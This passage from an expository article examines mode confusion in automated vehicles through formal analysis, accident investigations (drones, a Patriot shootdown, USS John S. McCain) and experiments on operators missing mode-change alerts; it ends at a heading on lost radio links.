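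Leveson's group found that a formal description of the software was not enough to identify mode confusion, so they added a simple model of what the user expects. Rodriguez and colleagues built this user model from a pilot's guide, for a partly invented system based on the MD-11 airliner. In their example, an aircraft that goes too fast while descending stops its descent by itself. The pilot sees a speed message on one screen, but the mode annunciator does not change. They also found that the guide and the software specification gave different conditions for moving from cruise to early descent, so a pilot who had learned the guide perfectly would have had the wrong model. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a broader hazard analysis to the problem, which can also cover organizations and safety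 culture.

### Conflicts as dead ends in a Petri net

*What the heck is it doing?* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais) uses a Petri net to model what the human and the machine can each do, which avoids guessing at the operator's beliefs. A Petri net is a diagram of places, which can hold tokens, and transitions, which move the tokens. A transition can fire only when every place leading into it holds a token, so Petri nets suit events that require both the human and the machine to be in the right state.

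One case happened by chance in July 2011, during a test of Ressac, an uncrewed helicopter. Ressac was flying the first phase of its plan, toward waypoint alpha, when rain began and the safety pilot took manual control. On the way to land, the pilot accidentally flew over alpha, and the software registered the waypoint and moved on to phase two. The message that should have moved the human team's procedure to phase two had no effect, because that step required the helicopter to be on autopilot. When the rain stopped, the pilot handed control back, and Ressac headed for the second waypoint. The team expected it to resume phase one and began to panic, and none of them worked out what it was doing.

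In the Petri net, the software's token is in phase two, but the human's token is stuck in phase one because the transition that would move it needs an event that will never occur again. Pizziol and colleagues call this a deadlock, meaning that at least one transition can no longer fire. The helicopter kept flying its plan despite the deadlock.

Software can find such dead ends without a definition of "phase one". Pizziol and colleagues note that detecting contradictions in meaning directly would require someone to list every possible contradiction in advance. But not every wrong belief leads to a dead end. In the drone example, pressing Mission makes the stick usable again, so no transition is permanently blocked. A search for permanent dead ends would probably miss that fault, although the table of paired states shows it.

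A mismatch between the machine's state and the operator's belief can come from a hidden transition, a change that one side can make without the other seeing it. Designers can remove the hidden transition by making the state change only for both sides together, or they can inform the other side of the change. Informing a person is less reliable because the person may miss or misread the message.

Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, model authority itself as a Petri net. They distinguish three grades of authority: access lets an agent use a resource, pre-emptability lets it take the resource from the other agent, and a control guarantee prevents the other agent from taking it back. The operator can use the stick to pre-empt the drone's autopilot during an ordered return, but not during a low-battery return, when the autopilot has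 a control guarantee.

### Where the operator's model comes from

The comparison depends on correctly identifying what the operator believes. Rushby concedes that analysts have no direct access to a mental model, and proposes using a plausible general one, taken from training material or from a simple expectation such as "this button should behave like a toggle". This is reasonable for finding design faults, because designers should know if the machine doesn't behave as its manual describes, whatever any particular operator thinks. But if the analysis finds no mismatch, it shows only that the design would not surprise someone who holds that model.

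People's models differ widely. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator experiment knew very different amounts about the approach mode, so no single model could have represented them all. Analysts can run several models quickly, since none of Rushby's searches took more than a quarter of a second. He proposes starting with the manual and removing the rules that people rarely use, because cognitive research suggests that people simplify in this way. Operators may well forget the drone's low-battery rule, for example. Analysts still need to test people to find out how many operators hold each model, and the search cannot show whether an operator will recall the right model under pressure.

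Newer work tries to learn the model of the operator instead of writing it by hand. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) criticizes earlier studies for relying mostly on fixed models or on models of how people ought to behave. Its algorithm repeatedly queries a computer simulation of a driver's thinking and builds a small state machine from the responses. A second program then looks for a control strategy that stays safe whatever the modeled driver does. The researchers demonstrated this on a simplified driving task, but had not yet applied the step that refines the driver model when a strategy fails. The state machine predicts what the driver will do, not which mode the driver believes the car is in, so it could help a car respond to an inattentive driver without detecting that the driver is confused.

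### Learned and language-model-driven autonomy

According to *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), understanding a mode includes knowing the system's responses, its goals and priorities, and the conditions for switching. The paired-state method covers switching well, responses only as far as the analyst has written them down, and goals hardly at all.

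That is adequate for a drone that uses a neural network only to steer around trees in Mission mode. The rules for entering and leaving the mode are still a short list, so the table would look the same. But the comparison would not reveal that the drone balances speed and clearance differently than its operator expects.

Language models can also help to write the model of the machine. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses them to generate a state machine from written requirements for a component between the operator and the autopilot. The component passes the operator's commands through in one mode and takes control in three others, for normal running, slowing near an obstacle and avoiding a collision. The language models help to design this controller but do not drive the vehicle. Their output is an ordinary state machine, so an analyst could compare it with an operator's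 model in the usual way.

A vehicle is harder to check when a language model chooses its next steps, because it may have no fixed list of modes. An analyst could try to learn an approximate state machine from the vehicle's behavior. However, the possible behavior of Hajnorouzi and colleagues' simulated driver was too rich for a finite state machine to capture exactly, and the same is likely true of a language model. A mismatch found in the approximation would be worth reproducing on the real vehicle, but finding none would be poor evidence of safety. Designers can keep the most important part checkable by using a small fixed program, outside the language model, to determine when the operator's stick takes control.

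## Mode changes the operator did not order

The drone that ignored its stick after a low battery was an invented example, but investigators have described real accidents that began in a similar way. In each, a mode or the holder of authority changed without the responsible operator intending it, although the radio link or control console was working. This can happen in four ways:

- The vehicle crosses a boundary, such as a height limit, that triggers a new mode.
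- A command that the operator gives for one purpose has a side effect on the mode.
- Someone else sends a command.
- Control moves from one station to another.

Boundaries and side effects cause indirect mode changes. In the other cases, the change usually follows a command, but the operator who has to deal with the result did not give it and may not know about it. A designer can block a stray command with a lock, but a boundary must trigger a change to be useful, so the operator has to learn of the change and know how to leave the new mode safely.

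### A drone crosses its height limit

*Malloy Aeronautics T150* (2024), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes a practice flight over farmland near Lincoln, England, on June 27, 2023. The pilot was flying a Malloy T150, an eight-motor cargo drone, in Stabilize mode, which gives the pilot full control of direction and thrust. A colleague at a ground station watched the drone's data and spoke to him by radio.

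The drone had a geofence, a virtual boundary around the flying area, with a ceiling of 40 meters. If the drone crossed the geofence, it would switch to Return to Launch. In this mode, the drone first climbs 2 meters, and the pilot's sticks have no effect.

The drone climbed faster than the pilot expected. His colleague warned him that it was nearing the ceiling, but he did not immediately understand the wording. The drone then crossed the ceiling, switched to Return to Launch and began its 2-meter climb. The pilot pulled the throttle down, as he would have in Stabilize, eventually to 2.6 percent, but this had no effect.

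The pilot's colleague told him which mode the drone was in. The pilot switched to Loiter, in which the software holds the drone's position, and about 0.6 seconds later switched back to Stabilize. He had control again, but with almost no throttle, so the drone dropped and rolled. He pushed the throttle to 100 percent in less than a second and overcorrected, because the drone weighed only 55 kilograms without cargo and its motors could produce 240 kilograms of thrust. When he switched to Loiter again, the drone was too far out of control for the software to recover it. It was heading toward him, so he closed the throttle and let it crash, twelve seconds after it had crossed the ceiling.

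Mode confusion can explain only his first reaction. By the time he moved the switch, he knew that the drone had breached the geofence, and he was right about both the mode it was in and the mode he was choosing. He had overlooked the throttle. Its setting was harmless in Return to Launch but took effect as soon as he left that mode. Comparing only the modes, as in the table for the four-state drone, would have shown no mismatch at that moment. To find the mismatch, the analyst would have had to include the throttle stick's position in the state.

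CHIRP's *Loss of control following geofence breach*, a commentary from an aviation safety charity, blames the pilot's understanding of what the drone would do after he moved the switch. The details from the AAIB point at least as much to habit. Pilots at this operator normally canceled the return after a breach to save time, and this pilot did so without thinking about the throttle. If habit was the problem, explaining the rules to him again would not have helped much.

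The operator made several changes:

- It now trains pilots to leave an automatic mode by switching to Loiter, so that the throttle setting on the controller does not carry over.
- It stopped using Stabilize, which the manufacturer regarded as a fallback for when several sensors had failed.
- It decided to keep the ground station's audible alert for mode changes switched on. The alert had been off during the accident flight, although the pilot could have heard it over the radio.
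- It adopted standard phrases for radio calls.

Loiter addresses the throttle problem directly. The operator could also have raised the 40-meter ceiling, because its permit allowed flights up to 120 meters, but nobody had considered whether that ceiling suited the flight.

The AAIB also found that six of the operator's risk assessments relied on the geofence to limit harm, but the operator's safety documents contained no procedure for the pilot to follow after a breach. It recommended that the UK regulator check for such procedures before approving operations that depend on a safety feature.

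### One click too few

On June 19, 2020, a pilot at an airfield in Queensland wanted to taxi a small jet, a Mephisto, back to its hangar after an automatic test flight. The aircraft was 3.1 meters long and could weigh up to 35 kilograms. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the event from the aircraft's data and the pilot's account.

The pilot's controller had a three-position switch for automatic mode. The top position turned the mode off, and the other two turned it on. The pilot moved the switch one position instead of two, so the aircraft stayed in automatic mode while the pilot believed it was under manual control.

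Mephisto pilots normally began a taxi by pushing the throttle to 100 percent, waiting six or seven seconds for the turbine to respond, and then throttling back. But under the software's rule for breaking off a landing, the aircraft would go to full power and override the pilot's controls if it was in automatic mode, was still in the landing stage and received a throttle command above 90 percent. The pilot had already ordered a change that did not happen. Pushing the throttle then met all three conditions and unintentionally triggered the rule.

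The jet accelerated and did not respond to the command to throttle back. It was close to the pilot and moving toward other people. The pilot considered grabbing it but judged it too fast, so he or she toggled the automatic switch again. This restored control, and the pilot steered the jet across the airfield into a fence, with only minor damage.

This is the most familiar form of mode error, and the pilot missed two cues that could have revealed it. The flaps had stayed extended although the controller was set to retract them, and the switch had clicked once instead of twice. The ATSB considered distraction and expectation among the possible reasons, and judged fatigue the most likely. The pilot had been working 12 to 14 hours a day. As the operator's chief remote pilot, they were also one of three people monitoring the crew for fatigue, and nobody was monitoring those three.

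The switch previously had two off positions and one on position for automatic mode. The operator reversed this to two on and one off because a pilot might accidentally knock an aircraft out of automatic mode while it was far out of sight. The new layout made that mistake less likely, but it also made it easier to leave automatic mode on by accident. The controller had two two-position switches, but the operator had assigned both to return-to-launch in case one failed.

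After the accident, the operator fitted two-position mode switches. It also added a guarded kill switch that puts the aircraft in manual mode and cuts its thrust, and it told crews to shut the engine down on the runway and push the aircraft back by hand. The new mode switches prevent this error, and the kill switch would also help with unforeseen ones, since the pilot can use it without knowing which mode the aircraft is in.

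### An order to get ready

A command with a side effect may have had deadlier results in Iraq, but the official evidence is incomplete. On April 2, 2003, US Patriot missiles shot down a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the Patriot system prompts the crew before engaging a target in semi-automatic mode but engages without their input in automatic mode. An officer who orders a launcher to be ready, assuming that someone must still approve the shot, could therefore cause an automatic launcher to fire.

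In the official summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, US Central Command confirmed an order of roughly this kind, reporting that a command center ordered the battery "to launch status". But according to the same summary, the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile" against what they thought was an Iraqi missile, which suggests that they meant to fire. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) also reports that operators at two batteries and the command center all mistook the jet for a missile. If they intended the launch, they were confused about the target but not necessarily about the mode.

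The evidence for automatic mode is weaker still. The MIT slides report only that the Patriot shootdowns are "believed" to have happened in that mode. That is hard to reconcile with the loss of a British Tornado eleven days before the F/A-18. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command concluded the Patriot crew had fired in that incident. After the F/A-18 was lost, commanders barred crews from using fully automatic launcher modes, according to a secondary account, Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The ban shows that commanders thought the mode was dangerous, but they could have thought so without knowing that it had caused this launch. The case is best treated as a plausible but unconfirmed example.

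### A drone boat wakes up under tow

On June 23, 2025, support boats were towing US Navy drone boats out of a California harbor for a test. One of the drones started up, passed its towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was not seriously hurt. Three accounts explain the accident differently. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports the Navy's version, David Jeans reported another for Reuters that August, and Katrina Manson gives the most detailed in her book *Project Maven* (2026).

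| Account | Basis | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | Preliminary investigation | An "inadvertent command" turned on the engine |
| Reuters | One unnamed person with direct knowledge | Software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and the separate autonomy software |
| Manson | A later safety investigation | An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode |

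According to Manson, the drone's engine was in neutral and its autonomy mode was off when the tow began. Crews were not supposed to enable autonomy until the boats were well out to sea. Once in autonomy mode, the drone had to stay 80 meters away from every other object, but it was tied to the towboat. It sped off, pulling on the towline, and swerved from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat overturned. The captain could not take control of the drone. It then turned back toward him in the water, for reasons that remain unclear, and another towboat moved between them. A third boat completed the rescue about three minutes after the drone first moved.

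The captain was therefore towing a drone that was in autonomy mode when it should have been inert. The captain made no mode error in the usual sense, since towing was the assigned task and no control on the towboat could have changed the drone's mode. Someone on the dock had sent the command, and the captain, who was in danger, had no authority over the drone.

The three accounts are partly compatible. The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a malfunction had produced the command, and Manson's account offers an answer. But disabling a lock should only allow a boat to enter autonomy mode, not make it do so. Manson writes that the mode had "somehow turned on", which is consistent with the software failures that Reuters reported, though none of the accounts confirms a connection. L3Harris, which supplied this drone's autonomy software, told Manson that the operator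 was not its employee and defended the software's record.

Manson reports that the drone boats got a physical button that blocks accidental commands of this kind and a prominent display of their current mode. The display could warn a towing crew before they attach the line, but it would have done little for this captain once the drone began to move, because knowing the mode would not have let the captain change it. The button is the stronger repair because it prevents a remote message alone from activating the boat.

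Sometimes a robot changes mode when nobody has sent a command. In March 2025, a Velos V3 drone on a test flight in Wales began a planned landing sequence, and its pilot selected automatic mode to continue the route. AAIB's *Velos V3* (2026) records that the drone then changed to an altitude-holding mode without a command, changed back to automatic, and fell to the ground. It was the first flight since the operator had fitted a transponder, a device that broadcasts the aircraft's position. AAIB concluded that the transponder had probably contributed to interference, which the drone received as control inputs. The operator has since switched to a lower-power device. A physical lock would not prevent this kind of mode change, because a drone in flight has to accept mode commands by radio.

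### Steering that moved to another console

Control can also move between stations while all the operators are in the same room. The clearest investigated case is the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore on August 21, 2017, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer was crewed, but its sailors steered it through software consoles, and any of several stations could hold control of the steering.

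The sequence comes from the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. At 4:36 a.m., the commanding officer ordered the steering changed from automatic to backup manual. In that mode, another station could take over the steering without the helmsman's agreement. At about 5:19, the commanding officer saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the speed at once. He ordered the watch team to give speed control to a second sailor, at the "lee helm" station beside the helmsman, and to leave the steering with the helmsman.

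At 5:20:39, the lee helm took control of the steering as well. The change centered the rudder. The helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right to keep the ship on course, so the ship began to turn left. His wheel no longer moved the rudder, and he reported that he had lost steering.

Nothing had broken. The steering was at the lee helm, in a computer-assisted mode, but the bridge team believed that it had failed. They acted on that belief, and other errors with the controls made matters worse:

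- The commanding officer ordered the ship to slow down. The throttles for the two propeller shafts were not linked, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left one. The right shaft kept driving at its old speed for another 68 seconds, which turned the ship further left.
- Sailors in a separate steering compartment at the stern took control. They did not first check the rudder position set on their console, which was 33 degrees left.

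The crew corrected both errors, but too late. The ships collided at about 5:24, less than four minutes after the steering had moved.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated separately and published its report as *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. In findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the board concluded that the lee helm probably took the steering unilaterally by mistake, and that the design of the touch-screen controls made such errors more likely. Singapore's investigators also found confusion about which station was steering, according to Professional Mariner's *Report cites 'sudden turn' by USS John S. McCain before fatal collision*.

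The NTSB found that an emergency override button on the console would have restored control of the steering and probably prevented the collision, but nobody pressed it. Like the Mephisto's kill switch, the button did not require anyone to work out where control had gone. According to the US Navy, no one on the bridge had been properly trained to use the console during a steering failure. Several of the sailors who handled the steering had come temporarily from another ship with a different system, and the written procedures did not explain how to transfer control.

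Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) reports that the Navy had put more than 100 reform recommendations into effect within two years. These recommendations cover much more than steering, and their number does not show whether the Navy had made an accidental transfer harder.

Small drones can have the same problem with far simpler equipment. In March 2025, a Phoenix Wings Orca shut down in flight and crashed in Warwickshire, England. It had a remote pilot and a safety pilot, each with controls. As on the McCain, the relevant setting was at a station other than the one in normal use. The AAIB found that the safety pilot's hand controller was still set to "disarm" when the aircraft took off, and that this mismatch and a software bug together caused the accident.

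### When switching off a function moves a duty

An operator can also order a mode change correctly and still overlook some of its effects. On August 7, 2024, a 16-foot autonomous boat struck a rowing boat on the Patapsco River in Baltimore. The rower jumped clear just before impact. According to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*, the test required the crew to disable the autonomous boat's collision avoidance. A reduced crew was observing from a separate boat nearby.

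Unlike the operators in the other cases, the testers had chosen the mode their autonomous boat was in. But switching off collision avoidance also moved the lookout duty from the software to the support crew. The US Coast Guard identified five contributing factors, including the test itself. The published facts do not establish whether anyone on the support boat wrongly thought the autonomous boat would still avoid traffic. They do suggest treating such a switch as a handover. Before disabling the function, the test team should name the person who takes over the lookout and make sure that person can see the surrounding water and stop the boat in time.

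### What accident reports can and cannot show

Accident reports are most reliable about what the machine did, and investigators can often establish the actual mode and the operator's inputs precisely. The T150's data show that it was in Loiter for about 0.6 seconds, and the Mephisto's data show that automatic mode stayed on.

The mode the operator assumed is harder to establish, because no instrument records it. Investigators have to infer it from people's actions and memories. The Mephisto pilot remembered feeling one click but not how far the switch had moved. The T150 pilot thought he had applied too much throttle because his control sticks were set shorter than he was used to. That may be right, but the AAIB reports it as his opinion. An operator who has just learned what the machine was really doing may also struggle to recall what they believed a minute earlier.

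The reports can show that an event contributed to an accident, but they rarely show how much. AAIB notes that a higher geofence would have prevented the T150's mode change, but a different throttle setting or a longer stay in Loiter might also have prevented the crash. Investigators can also choose different causes from much the same facts. The Navy's 2017 report on the McCain emphasized the crew's mistakes and lack of knowledge, while NTSB named the Navy's own lack of oversight as the probable cause, although both agreed about where steering control had gone. Such reports are also a poor basis for deciding who was at fault, since AAIB (2024) states that it does not investigate for that purpose.

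Accident reports are a poor guide to frequency. Pilots at the T150's operator routinely canceled returns, so the same action must have done no harm many times before. Nobody reported how many times, so the risk of the habit cannot be calculated. Less serious drone accidents often get only a brief entry based largely on the account of the person in command, and AAIB (2026) warns that it cannot assure the accuracy of that information. Public databases contain even less information. The AI Incident Database's entry on the towboat, *U.S. Navy Unmanned Vessel Reportedly Capsized Support Boat After Receiving Inadvertent Command* (2026), dates from a year after the accident and relies on a single press report, although people at the Navy, the Pentagon and several companies knew of the accident at once.

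We therefore cannot tell from these cases which kind of unordered change is most common, or whether such changes are becoming more frequent. Operators could learn a lot from data they may already have. Many autopilots log every mode change and the stick positions, on uneventful flights as well as those that crash. A company with a fleet of drones could use these logs to count how often its pilots cancel an automatic return, and how often the throttle is nearly closed when they do.

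## Why operators miss changes that are announced

Announcing a mode change that the operator did not order helps only if the operator takes in the announcement, and someone absorbed in a task may not. Psychologists call this attentional tunneling. *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling* (Regis, Dehais and colleagues, 2012) quotes a definition by Christopher Wickens, in which a person attends to one channel of information, one diagnosis or one goal "for a duration that is longer than optimal", given the likely consequences of neglecting everything else.

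That definition includes a judgment about consequences. An operator who ignores a warning for ten seconds to finish reading a sign is tunneling only if the delay was likely to do more harm than reading the sign did good. Investigators usually make this judgment after a crash, when the harm is obvious. Tessier and Dehais cite a French accident-investigation report that attributes more than 40 percent of casualties in light-aircraft crashes to tunneling. That figure depends heavily on what the investigators inferred about the pilots' attention.

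Perseveration is persisting with a goal after it has stopped making sense. It often accompanies tunneling, and a conflict with the machine may contribute to both. Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle that begins when an unexpected change of plan puts the operator in conflict with the machine. The operator concentrates on regaining control, misses the information that would explain the change, and so misunderstands the situation, which prolongs the conflict. *The perseveration syndrome in the pilot's activity*, a paper on an Airbus research program, attributes perseveration to stress, which makes it harder to shift attention.

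### A robot that leaves in the middle of a job

Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, tested this idea with a real ground robot and 23 defense staff from two French aerospace institutions. Each participant worked from one screen in a closed room without a view of the robot. Video from the robot's camera filled the upper part of the screen, and the rest showed a map, the current mission stage, battery and sensor status, and a mode annunciator. In manual mode the participant drove with a joystick. In supervised mode the robot followed waypoints, but the participant could take over by moving the joystick and kept control until releasing it.

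The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a target, a metal panel with a short message on each side. The participant then took manual control to read both messages, which meant bringing the camera within 1.5 meters of the panel. During this task, an experimenter triggered a simulated low battery. The robot switched to supervised mode and headed back to base, and three things changed on the screen:

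- The battery icon turned orange, with the words "Low battery" below it.
- The mode annunciator changed to "Supervised" and flashed twice.
- The mission stage changed from "Search target" to "Back to base".

The researchers had prepared the participants for this event. They had described the three signs, told participants to let the robot go home immediately, had them practice the situation once, and checked that everyone understood the instructions.

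Even so, eight of the 12 people in the control group kept trying to read the target. The robot's behavior surprised them, but they said afterwards that they had not noticed the low battery or any other change on the screen. The other four noticed the failure and let the robot return.

The joystick probably helped to hide the mode change. It still moved the robot, as it would have in manual mode, so participants got no sign of their mistake until they let go and the robot rolled away. The participant and the robot both had what Tessier and Dehais call pre-emptability, so each could keep taking the steering from the other.

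### Looking without taking it in

After the battery event, the control group looked at the video 91 percent of the time. The simplest explanation for why participants persisted is that they never looked at the three signs, and Tessier and Dehais report that the relevant information had not been seen.

*Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010), an earlier report on the experiment, gives results for each person that don't fit that explanation. It lists 14 participants without the countermeasure, ten of whom persisted. Seven of those ten had looked at one or more of the signs during the conflict, and five had looked at the mode annunciator.

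The two groups differed more in whether they looked at the battery icon. All four participants who understood the conflict looked at the icon and at least one other sign, while only one of the ten who persisted looked at the icon. The icon may have helped because it showed the reason for the change, whereas "Supervised" named only the new mode. But people who already suspected a problem may also have been more likely to check the battery. Even the four who understood the conflict took 6, 10, 18 and 35 seconds to resolve it.

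Making operators look at an annunciator is therefore not enough to ensure that they notice a change. In a simulator, some airline pilots looked at wrong modes but did not call them out.

### One experiment in several papers

*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) reports that nine of 13 participants persisted in the same task, but these were probably not new participants. The setup was the same, and four people again succeeded. The group's average age, years of education and number of screen areas viewed match what the 2011 control group would have had with one more persisting participant. The 14 people in the 2010 report appear to be the same group again, with one more. If so, the evidence that people persist in this situation comes from about 14 people, although the three papers' totals add up to 39.

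The 2012 paper is more useful as a second analysis because it separates those who persisted from those who did not. After the battery event, heart rates averaged 17 beats per minute above resting among the nine who persisted and 3 above among the other four. Those who persisted looked at about three areas of the screen, compared with nearly eight for the others.

Some of these differences existed before the robot changed mode. From the first stage of the mission, the four people who later noticed the failure looked at more of the screen and spent less time on the video. Dehais and colleagues suggest that some people may be more resistant to tunneling than others. The idea is reasonable to test, but a group of four is too small to justify using it to select operators.

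### Did the conflict cause the tunneling?

The researchers argue that the conflict acted as a stressor and narrowed the participants' attention. But in both 2011 groups, the share of time spent on the video had already risen with each stage before the battery event. The three signs also appeared just as the robot took control, before participants had struggled with it. The reading task therefore better explains why they missed the signs at first. The conflict may explain why most of those who persisted still had not understood the situation 50 seconds later.

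The heart-rate results don't establish that stress caused the narrowing. Dehais and colleagues reason that stress was the more likely cause because the visual demands of the task had not increased. However, steering a robot that keeps leaving is presumably harder than steering one that stays put, so effort alone could have raised heart rates. Commitment to the goal could also have caused the narrowing. The 2012 paper points out that people find it harder to drop a goal the longer and more strongly they have pursued it, which could happen without any conflict.

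The experiment had no group that saw the same low-battery signs while the robot stayed in manual mode. If such a group had missed the signs just as often, the conflict could not have caused the initial failure.

### Taking the video away

The proposed remedy came from earlier work with pilots. In *GHOST*, Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron proposed software that would follow a pilot's actions, detect a conflict and respond with a countermeasure. An ordinary alarm adds information to the display, but absorbed operators have to stop attending to something else before they can notice it. The countermeasure therefore removes what the operator is looking at.

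In the robot experiment it had these steps:

1. The video disappeared for one second.
2. An explanation of the robot's behavior took its place for three seconds. Mercier and colleagues give the wording as "Battery failure, robot returning to base".
3. The video returned, with the explanation still on top of it for another three seconds.
4. The explanation disappeared.

The robot stood still throughout these seven seconds.

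All 11 participants who received the countermeasure noticed the failure and understood what the robot was doing. Ten let it return, although the 2010 report shows that one of them took 26 seconds to give up control completely. The eleventh continued until the experiment ended, 50 seconds after the failure. This participant and the one who took 26 seconds both believed the battery would last long enough.

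These two understood the mode but disagreed with the decision to return. The countermeasure could explain that decision but not make them accept it. They were disobeying an instruction, but an operator who knows that the battery is low and takes one more look may be acting sensibly. Similarly, in an earlier flight-simulator experiment that Dehais and colleagues recall, two of 13 pilots who received a countermeasure continued to land although they knew it was dangerous.

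The two groups in the 2011 paper differed on every measure:

| After the low-battery event | Control group (12 people) | Countermeasure group (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Let the robot return | 4 | 10 |
| Average heart rate above resting | 11.5 beats per minute | 1.6 beats per minute |
| Share of time looking at the video | 91% | 60% |
| Screen areas viewed, out of 9 | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Change in rate of gaze switching since the previous stage | Down 32% | Up 328% |

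The number of people who let the robot return is the strongest evidence for the countermeasure. If the countermeasure had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap between the groups at least this large in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. But the groups are too small to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

The averages for gaze and heart rate are weaker evidence about attention. Someone who has handed the robot back no longer needs to steer and can relax and look around the screen. The decision to let the robot go could therefore partly explain the differences. The first eye movements avoid this problem because they came before the explanation appeared. During the one-second blank, nine of the 11 participants looked at another part of the screen. Five looked at the battery, three at the mission stage and one at the map.

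The papers also differ on how the researchers formed the groups. The 2011 paper reports random assignment, but Mercier and colleagues describe a first experiment without the countermeasure and a second with it. If the second group took part later, other differences between the sessions could have affected the results. The control group shrank from 14 people to 12 between the two papers without an explanation. Both missing participants appear to have persisted, so leaving them out made the countermeasure look slightly less effective.

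### Which part worked

The countermeasure combined several changes, any of which might have helped. The blank screen made people look away. The message appeared where they had been looking, and it gave both the reason for the change and the robot's new plan. The control group had to piece this together from three small signs. Stopping the robot also interrupted the struggle over the steering and left participants with nothing to drive for seven seconds. A message over the live video might have worked just as well, especially if the robot had stopped.

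Researchers could separate these effects by giving one group only the message, another only the blank screen and a third only the stop. The 2012 paper announced a larger replication with smaller indoor robots and more kinds of conflict. But the closest later tests used simulated air traffic control, where operators also have to notice alerts while busy with another task.

In *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014) tested five kinds of alert on 30 air traffic specialists, mostly engineers. One alert, modeled on the robot countermeasure, faded the other aircraft on the screen instead of removing them. Nobody missed this alert, but it impaired the main task of guiding an aircraft. Nobody missed a simple animated box around the aircraft concerned either, and it did not impair the main task, so there was little reason to hide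 anything, at least for that task.

In *Red Alert*, Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020) tried a milder method, tinting the whole screen orange-red for 0.3 seconds when an alert appeared but leaving everything visible. Twenty-two experienced controllers detected 69 percent of alerts with the flash and 58 percent without it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the main task. Nobody had told the controllers about the flash. With it, the half who worked out its purpose detected 92 percent of alerts, while the other half detected 47 percent. Some in the second group thought the flash was a software fault or a deliberate distraction.

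Saint-Lot and colleagues conclude that controllers would need training. This is plausible, but they grouped the controllers by what the controllers said afterwards, and those who were already better at spotting alerts may have found it easier to connect the flash with the alerts. Participants in the robot study had an advantage here because their countermeasure included an explanation in words.

### When the operator needs the picture

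The robot experiment provides little evidence about whether removing video is safe, because the robot was not moving while the video was gone. A ground robot can usually stop, and a multicopter can hover if it has enough battery and room, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying. In the T150 accident investigated by the AAIB, the drone crashed twelve seconds after crossing its height limit, so even a four-second interruption could be too long for a pilot who has to regain control.

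Many remote operators rely on video for most of their work. *Attune* (2026) describes people who spend long periods watching camera feeds from delivery robots, search-and-rescue robots and robots in hazardous areas. If one of these robots is close to a person, hiding the video could remove the information the operator needs most. Dehais and colleagues recommend the technique only as a last resort, when ordinary alerts have failed and there is a serious danger such as a collision. They see less risk when the same information is available elsewhere on the display.

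In the experiment, everyone in the countermeasure group received the countermeasure at the moment of the failure, including anyone who would have noticed the ordinary signs. Reserving it for people who are tunneling would require software that reliably recognizes them. Tessier and Dehais combined heart rate with several measures of where people looked, and show the resulting score for two participants. Both scored highest during manual driving, before the battery event. One then missed the change and the other understood it, so a high score did not distinguish a dangerous lapse from ordinary concentration.

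Regis and colleagues used data from the same experiment to look for eye measures that would work with any screen layout. The control group's eyes moved more slowly after the battery event, but the share of time spent in rapid eye movements did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers compared the whole control group with the countermeasure group, even though a third of the control group had noticed the failure.

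Another difficulty, newer studies suggest, is that normal eye movements change with the level of autonomy. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), 16 people operated a robotic arm with either a joystick or gaze-assisted supervisory control. Under supervisory control, they switched between the main areas of the display about 44 percent less often and looked at each area for longer. A detector that treated infrequent switching as tunneling could raise false alarms because the operator had changed to supervisory control.

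*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a driving-simulator study, found that drivers shifted their gaze more often while handing control to the car or taking it back, so attention doesn't always narrow during an autonomy shift. Those drivers were carrying out the transfer themselves, whereas the robot's operators were busy with another task when control changed.

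The conflict between operator and robot may be easier to detect than the operator's state of mind. Mercier and colleagues designed software that detects when two users try to control a resource that only one can control, such as the robot's steering. A robot returning on a low battery could therefore display an explanation when the operator first pushes the joystick, without tracking the operator's eyes or heart rate. Operators who knew what they were doing would also trigger this response, so a short message over the live video would be safer than a blank screen.

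## Lost links and failsafe behaviors

In the low-battery experiment, the robot's mode change at least appeared on the operator's screen. When a vehicle loses its radio link, the screen may stop updating. The vehicle then follows stored instructions, and the operator has to work out from memory what it is doing.

A control link consists of an uplink, which carries commands to the vehicle, and a downlink, which carries its status and pictures back. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger et al., 2020), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), counts the failure of either one as a lost link. If only the uplink fails, the operator can still watch the vehicle but cannot command it. Losing only the downlink leaves the operator able to send commands without seeing the result.

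### From the last signal to the link's return

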